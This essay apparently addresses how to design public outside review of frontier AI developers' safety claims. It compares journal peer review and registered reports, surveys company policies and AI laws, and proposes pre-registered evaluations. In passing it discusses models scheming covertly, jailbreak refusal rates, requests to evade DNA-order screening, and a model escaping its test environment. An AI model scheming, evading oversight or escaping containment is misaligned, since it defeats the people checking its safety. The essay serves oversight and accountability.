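# Designing public third-party review of frontier AI safety claims

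## AI safety claims and the scientific review practices compared with them

A few companies, called developers, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers publish documents arguing that these models are safe enough to use. Outside experts have begun to examine these documents and publish their judgements, a practice called external review. Scientific journals have relied on outside reviewers for much longer. Some journals now publish the reviews, name the reviewers, or judge a study's methods before anyone knows its results, and researchers have measured some of the effects. How useful those measurements are for designing AI reviews depends on what developers claim and how closely their documents resemble journal articles.

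### The documents and the claims in them

A safety claim is a developer's published statement that a model's risk, or a safeguard's performance, is within some bound. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish such claims from test scores in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. A benchmark score only describes a model, but it becomes part of a safety claim when somebody uses it to argue that the model is safe enough to release.

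Developers make these claims in several kinds of document. An evaluation report gives the results of tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards; the "system cards" and "model cards" that accompany new models often contain one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries adopted them later. A risk report is a developer's overall assessment of the risk from its models, drawing on tests, safeguards and argument. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* in August 2026. It covers what the models are unlikely to be able to do, how far safeguards would limit the harm, and the overall risk from misalignment.

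An inability argument holds that a model cannot do the harmful thing. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro and scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out its two premises. The first is that a model needs both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. The second is that, judging by proxy tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both premises hold, the conclusion follows, so a reviewer has to challenge a premise. Barrett and colleagues challenged the need for stealth with a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without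 any concealment.

Evaluation reports often give the conclusion in a single line. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Sol states that the model "does not reach the High threshold" for AI self-improvement, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

A safeguard claim concerns the protections around a model. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses 99% of jailbreak variants, which are prompts written to get past its refusals. To check that figure, a reviewer needs the prompts, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model, but developers commonly withhold the prompts and omit the rubric. The reviewer also needs to know which protections were switched on, because they can greatly change the refusal rate. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks,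 asked versions of OpenAI's model for help evading the screening of DNA orders. Every version with full production safeguards refused every request, while an early version without the separate filtering software refused 2.1%.

An overall risk judgement combines all the findings into a single rating, usually a word or two. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. A reviewer cannot rerun such a judgement and can only assess whether the evidence supports the rating.

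### Who checks a claim by default

By default, an AI developer's own staff run the tests, write the safety argument and decide whether it holds. Laws and company policies have begun to call for outside review, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols and scope of such review, or on how to disclose and act on the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside reviewers work from public information and public products. A developer that gives reviewers access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their assessment.

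Barrett and colleagues urge caution about a safety case that a developer writes for itself, because of confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and credit evidence for a conclusion one already holds. Writing a safety case encourages this bias because the author starts with the conclusion that the system is safe enough and then gathers support for it. The incentives conflict because the company that judges the risk also earns the revenue from release, and it may lose ground to competitors if it waits.

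Reviews have found gaps in the support for developers' safety claims. One step in Google DeepMind's safety case holds that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The document cites "threat modelling and examples" for this, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short analogy with human employees, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In August, Anthropic had one of its own models compare a draft risk report with internal records. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published the model's criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".

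This shows that errors and overstatements survive a developer's own drafting, but it doesn't prove a motive, since authors with nothing at stake also make mistakes. Safety engineers call the worst outcome "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the safety argument.

### Three practices from science

In ordinary peer review, an author sends a manuscript to a journal, an editor picks a few experts to read it, and the experts write reports recommending changes, acceptance or rejection. The editor then decides whether to publish it. Many journals don't publish the reports or tell the author who wrote them.

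Open peer review changes this in two ways that people often confuse. Under open reports, the journal publishes the text of the reviews, often with the authors' replies. Under open identities, it discloses the reviewers' names to the authors or to the public. A journal can adopt either without the other, by publishing unsigned reviews or by showing signed reviews only to the authors. A designer should treat the two separately because published reviews let readers check the reasoning, whereas naming reviewers exposes them personally.

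In post-publication critique, a reader finds a fault in a published document and describes it in a letter to the journal, on a comment platform or on a forum. Nobody appoints the critic, and the authors are free to answer, correct the document or ignore the criticism. In a journal, the editor may also investigate and issue a correction or a retraction. Much of the existing scrutiny of AI safety claims works this way. Mowshowitz posted his commentary on OpenAI's system card four days after the models' release, and Barrett and colleagues worked mainly from what Google DeepMind had already published.

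In a registered report, the main review happens before the authors have results. They submit their question, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers criticise the plan while the authors can still change it. The editor then promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the authors carry out the plan properly. After the authors run the study and write it up, the reviewers check that they followed the plan, explained any departures and drew conclusions that the data support. Because a disappointing result no longer prevents publication, the authors have less reason to adjust the analysis to get a more favourable one.

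### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Any of these practices could improve one outcome and worsen another. For example, signing reviews might make reviewers more careful but also more timid. The table lists four outcomes for comparing the practices.

| Outcome | Meaning | Common measures | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review quality | How well a review finds the faults in a claim and supports its own judgement | Raters score reviews against a checklist; researchers plant errors in a document and count how many the reviewers find | Raters may reward length or courtesy; planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones |
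| Candour | How far reviewers state the doubts and criticisms they actually hold | Comparing private with published remarks, or signed with unsigned reviews; confidential surveys | A milder review may be more polite without being less honest |
| Retaliation | Harm done to reviewers because of what they wrote, including lawsuits, harassment, lost work and lost access | Surveys of reviewers; court records; incident reports | Frightened reviewers write nothing that would provoke it |
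| Correction rate | The share of reported errors or hazards that lead to a documented correction or fix | Counting corrections against reports of errors | Some reports are wrong, and some fixes leave no public trace |

Scoring the quality of a review requires care because a sound conclusion can rest on poor evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. A score based only on whether the reviewer and developer agreed would have missed that finding about the evidence, which was the most useful part of the review.

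Secrecy affects measured correction rates because the public can't count corrections that nobody discloses. After SecureBio reported the 2.1% refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The public knows about this correction only because SecureBio described it.

Retaliation is the easiest of the four to mismeasure, because the count falls both when reviewers are safe and when they are so afraid that they soften what they write. The count also misses some retaliation, such as when a developer quietly declines to renew a contract. A low count is therefore reassuring only if there is also evidence that reviewers were candid.

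### Where the comparison with journals breaks down

AI safety review differs from journal review in at least five ways, so a review practice may work better or worse for AI safety claims than it did in journals.

Researchers answer criticism from journal reviewers partly because the editor may otherwise reject their article, whereas an AI developer can publish its risk report and release its model whatever the reviewers think. Findings from journals therefore overstate how much review would improve a risk report, where that improvement depends on the threat of rejection. They also overstate the harm from gatekeeping, because reviewers who cannot block a document cannot wrongly block a good one. In one case, the developer could block the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic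 had the right to block or redact METR's review of its August section on misalignment, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The developer making a safety claim also controls access to the evidence. Journal reviewers take much on trust too, but another laboratory can often repeat a published experiment, whereas nobody outside the developer can test an unreleased model without permission. For its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview. Findings about how well journal reviewers catch errors overstate how well reviewers can do on these terms. They may understate what is possible in an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like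 access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access, which goes well beyond what a journal reviewer normally sees.

The model is often in use before the review ends. SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra was fast: it received access on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release. Its public summary followed on December 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5 and covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Findings about pre-publication review therefore overstate how well reviews of AI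 safety claims can prevent harm. Findings about post-publication critique should carry over better, since that criticism also arrives late. Delay does give reviewers more evidence. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research on the February report's evidence alone, but agreed with it because further evidence had appeared since the model's release. Journal findings may therefore somewhat understate the accuracy of the final verdict.

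Some of the evidence for AI safety claims is secret, and some of that secrecy is justified. Anthropic points out that certain details would help malicious actors and that others are commercially sensitive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Journal findings on open reports and post-publication critique are therefore too optimistic a guide to how well these practices would work here, because both depend on readers being able to compare a judgement with the evidence for it. METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know where they are relying on trust.

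Few people are qualified to do this work, and Brundage and colleagues list the need for more auditors among the field's most urgent challenges. In a small field, a developer can often guess who wrote an unsigned review, and a reviewer who loses one developer's goodwill has few other developers to work with. Findings about journal review therefore overstate how candid reviewers of AI safety claims would be and understate their risk of retaliation. They probably also understate how much effort these reviewers would make, because journal reviewers are mostly volunteers who fit the task around other work, whereas Barrett and colleagues put six people on a single safety case for about a day a week over three months.

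## Deciding which claims are reviewed, when and on whose authority

Because qualified reviewers are scarce, the designer of a review system must decide which claims they examine. The designer must also decide what event starts a review, whether the developer has to wait for the result, and who can order a review that the developer does not want. Company policies, codes and laws already settle these questions for some developers, but few require anyone outside the company to check whether a safety claim is true.

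### Truth and compliance

An outside expert can test the model, judge the developer's argument about it, or check whether the developer followed its own procedures. A developer can pass the last of these, a compliance review, and still be wrong about the risk. For example, if its policy requires a test of biological knowledge before every release, the compliance reviewer confirms that staff ran the test on time and that the right executive signed off on it, but not that the test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous model.

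Anthropic (2026) lists its own shortfalls from the first year of its safety policy in the policy's change log. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in both cases, but the second lapse is more serious because a poorly prompted model can look safer than it is.

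Compliance reviews are useful because a safety argument may depend on monitoring or access controls that staff have let lapse, but they can't replace a judgement on the claim itself. Reviewers who make that judgement should start with claims that support a release or a major internal use, where a mistake could do severe harm and the public lacks the evidence to check them. The claim that safeguards stop a capable model from helping to make biological weapons is a good candidate.

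### Anthropic's policy

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers external review of the company's risk reports. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic must obtain at least one full review of a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Any one of four parties can decide that the redactions are that heavy: the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

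The first condition is demanding because a model counts as highly capable only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. That happens if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon without meeting either test. A heavily redacted report on that model would need no external review unless the Trust asked for one.

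Anthropic also controls the definition of the threshold, which it revised in April and again in July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it by as much, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might well continue rather than accelerate, but an interested party is still deciding when review becomes compulsory. Applying the threshold also takes judgement. In February, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that an earlier version had been crossed, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

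Since April 29, 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of a risk report, whether or not the two conditions hold. This is the only power in the policy to order a review over management's objections. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. But the review may be private, so the public might never learn the findings.

Reviewers must have experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and incentives to be candid. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody conducting the review may have close personal ties to its staff. They receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Their written review covers whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, how to reduce the risks further, and whether the public redactions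 are reasonable. Section 3.6 therefore covers whether safety claims are true, and a required review produces a public document.

The policy requires reviewers to protect confidential information but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic treated them. However, the terms of METR's August review gave Anthropic the right to block publication. A designer should therefore read the reviewer's contract as well as the policy.

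Nothing in section 3.6 delays a release. Anthropic sends the risk report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the policy officer normally make the final decision. The section applies only to risk reports, which appear every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but no outsider has to review that analysis.

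Separately, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" and does not commit Anthropic to publishing the review. The research institute GovAI assessed the February 2026 version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting. The Trust gained its new powers later, and these reduce that reliance only if the Trust uses them.

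### The European code

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers one way to meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and can show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

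Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exemptions. A developer needs no external evaluators if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot secure any after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could matter a good deal while auditors are so scarce, because developers can truthfully say that they looked and found none.

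The Code goes beyond compliance because outsiders examine the model's risks. They don't necessarily get to judge the developer's whole argument, so even competent tests could miss a false premise about how people supervise the model. Developers report to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only a summary, and only when that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement scheduled to begin a year later.

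### State laws in America

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, these developers must hire an auditor every year.

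Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer pays the auditor, but may not make the fee depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

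The audit mainly covers whether the developer wrote, published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and whether its internal controls work. The developer still writes that framework and sets its thresholds. But the section of the Act under audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section has grounds to ask whether the developer's safety claims are true. The prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, even if they prove wrong. How far this prohibition widens the audit will depend on how auditors interpret their task, and none has yet had to do so.

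California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act follow much the same template. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, as the law firm Cooley confirms in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Developers must disclose how far they used third-party evaluators, and can comply by disclosing that they used none. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York has amended its law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027.

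| Arrangement | What outsiders must check | Are findings public? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, section 3.6 | Truth of the risk report's claims | Yes, unless the Trust requests a private review | Now, if both conditions hold or the Trust asks |
| Anthropic, annual review | Compliance with its own procedures | No commitment to publish | Now, about once a year |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | The model's systemic risks, by testing | A summary at most | Rules since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
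| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act, including its ban on misleading claims | Summary and redacted report | Annually from January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Only the developer's own reports | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | Only the developer's own reports | From January 2027 |

### What should start a review

A release is the most obvious trigger for review because it is public and hard to dispute, but it comes too late for some risks. A model that could sabotage research or speed up AI development can do so inside the company before any customer uses it. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind. Large developers in Illinois must send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months. Neither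 rule requires outside review, so a designer who wants these claims reviewed should make large-scale internal use a separate trigger.

Capability thresholds direct reviewers to the most dangerous models, but somebody has to decide when a model has crossed one. Reviewers and developers can disagree about this, and a developer that wants to avoid review has a reason to find that its model falls just short. An annual audit avoids this dispute because it happens even if the developer insists that nothing has changed, but developers may release and retire several models between audits. Fixed dates therefore work best as a minimum, with other triggers for additional reviews.

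A material change should also reopen a review, since a new safeguard, a further round of training or wider access can make the old conclusion outdated. Under the Illinois General Assembly's definition of a framework, developers describe how they themselves decide when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. A reviewer could instead end each review by listing the changes that would void its conclusion.

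Incidents are the most neglected trigger for review. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but neither its law nor Anthropic's policy requires an external review afterwards. An incident is direct evidence about a safety claim. If a developer has said that its models cannot escape their test environment and one then does, the claim needs to be reviewed again, whenever that happens. Developers have sometimes accepted such reviews voluntarily. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

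### Before release or after it

A review before release can change what the public receives. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to fix a gap in the model's refusals, whereas a review after release could only have reported that users had been exposed to it. But it is difficult to find time for a review before release. One outside review of a safety case took about four person-months, and a risk report may contain several arguments of that size.

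That effort need not be spread over four months. Six people working full time could put in the same hours in about three weeks, which is close to the 18 days SecureBio had and within the 30 days Anthropic allows its reviewers. But full-time reviewers are hard to find, and some parts of a review, such as waiting for the developer's answers, can't be sped up. A deadline that assumes a full-time team will produce a superficial review if the reviewers have other jobs.

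Competition complicates any rule that makes a developer wait. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument has some force against a rule that binds a single company, but much less against a law that makes every frontier developer wait the same few weeks.

Review after release lets reviewers use evidence that has appeared in the meantime, as METR did with the claim about automated research. Broad judgements about overall risk gain the most from such evidence and take the longest to review. It is therefore sensible to require review before release only for the few narrow claims on which safe release depends, such as the performance of safeguards against biological misuse, and to let the review of the overall judgement finish later. The developer should say in advance what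 it will do if the reviewers disagree with that judgement. Without that commitment, reviewers who find a serious fault after release can do little more than publicise it.

### Voluntary access and the British dispute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests frontier models before release with the developers' consent. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that in September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its model Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The decision raised fears in Britain that the US government alone would review frontier models. METR, an outside evaluator, did assess the model, but Anthropic had chosen which outsiders would see it.

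Later that month, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the American government had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that testing before release would continue. He was "very confident" of access to the latest models, but warned that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

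The dispute lasted about a month and ended in the institute's favour, so it doesn't show that voluntary testing is worthless. The same institute had examined Anthropic's earlier models although no law required it. But the institute lost access when a developer, and then a foreign government, did not want it to have access, and it had no power to insist. A British law could have dealt with a reluctant developer more easily than with Washington, since American companies would still have faced conflicting demands from two governments. Reviewers in more than one country would make the system less fragile, provided that each can proceed without waiting for the others.

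Compulsory review also has drawbacks. Cooley warns developers that an audit report may become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider the role of legal privilege, which can keep some documents out of court. A developer that follows this advice may tell an auditor as little as the law permits, while one that volunteers for review has some reason to be open. The penalties are also small relative to these companies' revenue. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue at which the law begins to apply.

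Anthropic's voluntary policy provides for reviewing whether its safety claims are true, but the company can rewrite the policy. Illinois requires an audit every year, though the audit may never test whether a developer's claims are true. The law should require review of whether the main safety claims are true, and an authority outside the company should be able to order extra reviews. Developers could still grant more access than the law requires. Anthropic itself writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

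### The proposed standards body

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an arrangement between company policy and law, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It will reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) cites people familiar with the plan who said the companies then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

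The companies' model is FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA has power because the law requires most brokers to join it and a federal agency supervises it. A body without government oversight would have neither advantage, so its members could leave when a review became inconvenient, and a developer that never joined would face no review.

It could still become influential through the state laws. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for frontier AI. If the new body writes the first widely used set, developers may end up drafting the standards for their own compulsory audits. California offers a public alternative. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, its legislature has passed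 SB 813, which would have a state agency convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which would bar unregistered auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Designers who rely on the industry's standards should at least insist that people who don't work for the developers hold a majority of the votes on them.

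## Fixing the tests before the results are known

A developer that sees its test results before deciding how to judge them can often find a way to pass. It can drop tasks that now look badly designed, raise the threshold, or report whichever run went best. Each choice can seem reasonable to honest staff who already believe the model is safe. Scientists face the same temptation, and the registered report is their most thorough defence against it.

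### How the two stages remove bias

Researchers proposed the registered report at two journals in 2012, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Reviewers first approve the study plan, and the journal accepts the study in principle. Once the study is finished, reviewers compare it with the plan.

*The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the biases that this sequence should remove. One is selective reporting, in which researchers run many analyses and publish only the ones that worked. In a registered report, researchers must include the result of every planned analysis and label any others as unplanned.

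Researchers can also change their hypothesis after seeing the results, which is known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). For example, a researcher who expects a drug to improve memory but finds that it improves mood might write the paper as if mood had been the target all along. A plan approved beforehand exposes the switch. PCI Registered Reports, a service that reviews such studies independently of journals, requires authors to keep their hypotheses unchanged and to mark every edit to the approved text.

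The format also stops reviewers from judging methods by whether they like the result, because the first-stage review takes place before there are any results. At the second stage, reviewers may not reopen the approved question or methods, and editors may not reject the paper over a flaw that everyone missed earlier. Chambers edits registered reports at three journals, and when the article appeared, none of them had rejected a paper at this stage.

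### Comparisons with ordinary papers

If these biases inflate the number of successful predictions in ordinary papers, registered reports should contain more failed predictions. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

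A 96% success rate is too high to believe. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, point out that even if every hypothesis were true, studies with the commonly used 80% chance of detecting a real effect would miss it a fifth of the time. On that reasoning, distortion in the ordinary papers accounts for at least 16 of the 52 percentage points between the two formats.

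Later comparisons found a similar pattern. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. A closer reading of 12 papers of each kind found some HARKing in the ordinary papers and none in the registered reports. The gap is narrower in sport science. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found support for the first hypothesis in 70% of registered reports and 86% of ordinary articles, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. Across all hypotheses, the rates were 54% and 79%, but the sample included only ten registered reports.

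Registered reports also score well on quality. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals. The raters judged the methods before reading the results. On average they rated the registered reports higher on all 19 criteria, much higher for the rigour of the methods and analysis and slightly higher for novelty. The center promotes registered reports, so it had an interest in the outcome, but Chambers and Tzavella note that the preference held even among raters who were neutral or sceptical about the format.

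The main weakness of all these comparisons is that authors choose the format. Careful researchers may be more likely to choose it, and their ordinary papers might also be better than average. Authors who are guaranteed publication may also test riskier ideas, which fail more often. Only about half of the hypotheses in published registered reports come from original studies. Most of the others come from replications, which are sometimes done because somebody already doubts the earlier work. Journals also choose which plans to accept. *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports* (Hardwicke and Ioannidis, 2018) reports that the 29 journals that answered its survey had received 334 plans and accepted 87 in principle, although some of the rest may still have been under review.

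Matching papers by lead author, as Soderberg and colleagues partly did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the same person may save their best ideas, or their most doubtful ones, for a registered report. Random assignment would settle the matter, and journals have begun randomised trials of a related policy, which the center describes in *The Registered Revisions Project*. A June 2026 review of the research in psychology, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, still called the evidence limited and suggested that the benefits may depend on how well journals run the process. We can conclude that registered reports reduce biased reporting, but not that they account for the whole gap between 44% and 96%.

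### Plans that nobody enforces

Many researchers use a less demanding method called preregistration. They post a dated plan in a registry before collecting data, but no reviewer has to approve it and no journal promises to publish the results. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues reviewed studies from several disciplines and found mixed evidence for preregistration and much clearer evidence for registered reports.

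Authors often depart from a plan that nobody enforces. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* against their plans. All but two departed from the plan, and only one disclosed every departure. Some departures were trivial, but Hilda Bastian lists more serious ones in PLOS's *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*. Fourteen studies reported analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of them disclosed this. Five left out planned analyses, and only two of those explained why.

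Recent and larger studies are no more encouraging. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, presented at a 2025 congress on peer review) found frequent mismatches between 300 preregistrations and the papers that followed. It also compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 matched studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging 960 against 537, but were just as likely to report statistically significant results. In sport science, Bennett and colleagues found full support for the hypotheses in 45.5% of preregistered papers and 56.7% of others. Of 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis, 93 had registered a different one or none.

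Two points from this research matter for AI evaluations: the plan needs to be specific, and registered studies can go unpublished. In a study of economics trials that Bastian describes, Abel Brodeur and colleagues found that preregistration alone made no difference to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, but trials with a full analysis plan showed less of it. Peter Clayson's team traced 385 registered plans for studies of the brain's electrical activity, some of them registered reports. Only 92 had led to published papers, and 15 of those had kept fully to the plan, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*.

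Chambers and Tzavella recount that in 2018 only half of 70 journals offering registered reports required authors to make the approved plan public, partly because one of the first journals had left out this requirement and later ones copied it. By the time they did their own count, 87% of 213 journals required it. A public plan is still of little use unless somebody compares it with the final report, as the COMPare project did when it looked for switched outcomes in medical trials.

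### Why a developer is harder to bind than an author

A journal's promise to publish whatever the results works because authors want publication, and once that is guaranteed, a disappointing result does them little harm. A developer wants to release its model, and no sensible reviewer would promise to allow that whatever the tests show. Registering a safety test therefore limits the developer's freedom to adjust it, but the developer still has a reason to do so. In that respect the developer is more like a researcher who has preregistered a study, who still gains from a good result and often strays from the plan. Outsiders have to enforce the plan if registration is to work as well for AI safety claims as it has for registered reports.

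Self-selection would also do more damage in AI than in science, where the format may attract unusually careful authors. A voluntary scheme for AI would attract developers that expect to pass, so the public would see many successes while the most doubtful claims went unregistered. Registration should therefore be compulsory for the narrow claims on which safe release depends. At the workshop Bastian describes, Isabelle Boutron argued that trial registries make medical researchers collectively accountable, because outsiders can see which planned trials never reported results. That only works when nearly all trials are registered.

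### A registered evaluation

A registered evaluation applies the two stages to a test used to support a safety claim. Reviewers approve six items before anyone tests the final model. The last column of the table gives an example of each item, using an invented claim that a model succeeds in fewer than 20% of attempts to break into company networks.

| Item | What reviewers approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
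| Threat | Who could do what harm, and why the tasks represent it | A criminal without hacking skills breaks into a small company's network |
| Task set | The number and difficulty of the tasks, and who holds them | 40 unpublished tasks that reviewers draw at random from a pool of 400 |
| Elicitation | The effort spent drawing out the model's full ability | No refusals, the best available tools, 100 million tokens per task, one attempt each |
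| Threshold | The success rate that would matter, and why | 20% |
| Decision rule | The scores that count as a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result | At most 5 solved is a pass; inconclusive if a check on the test fails |
| Permitted deviations | Changes the developer may make without a new review | Replacing broken tasks from the same pool before anyone sees a score |

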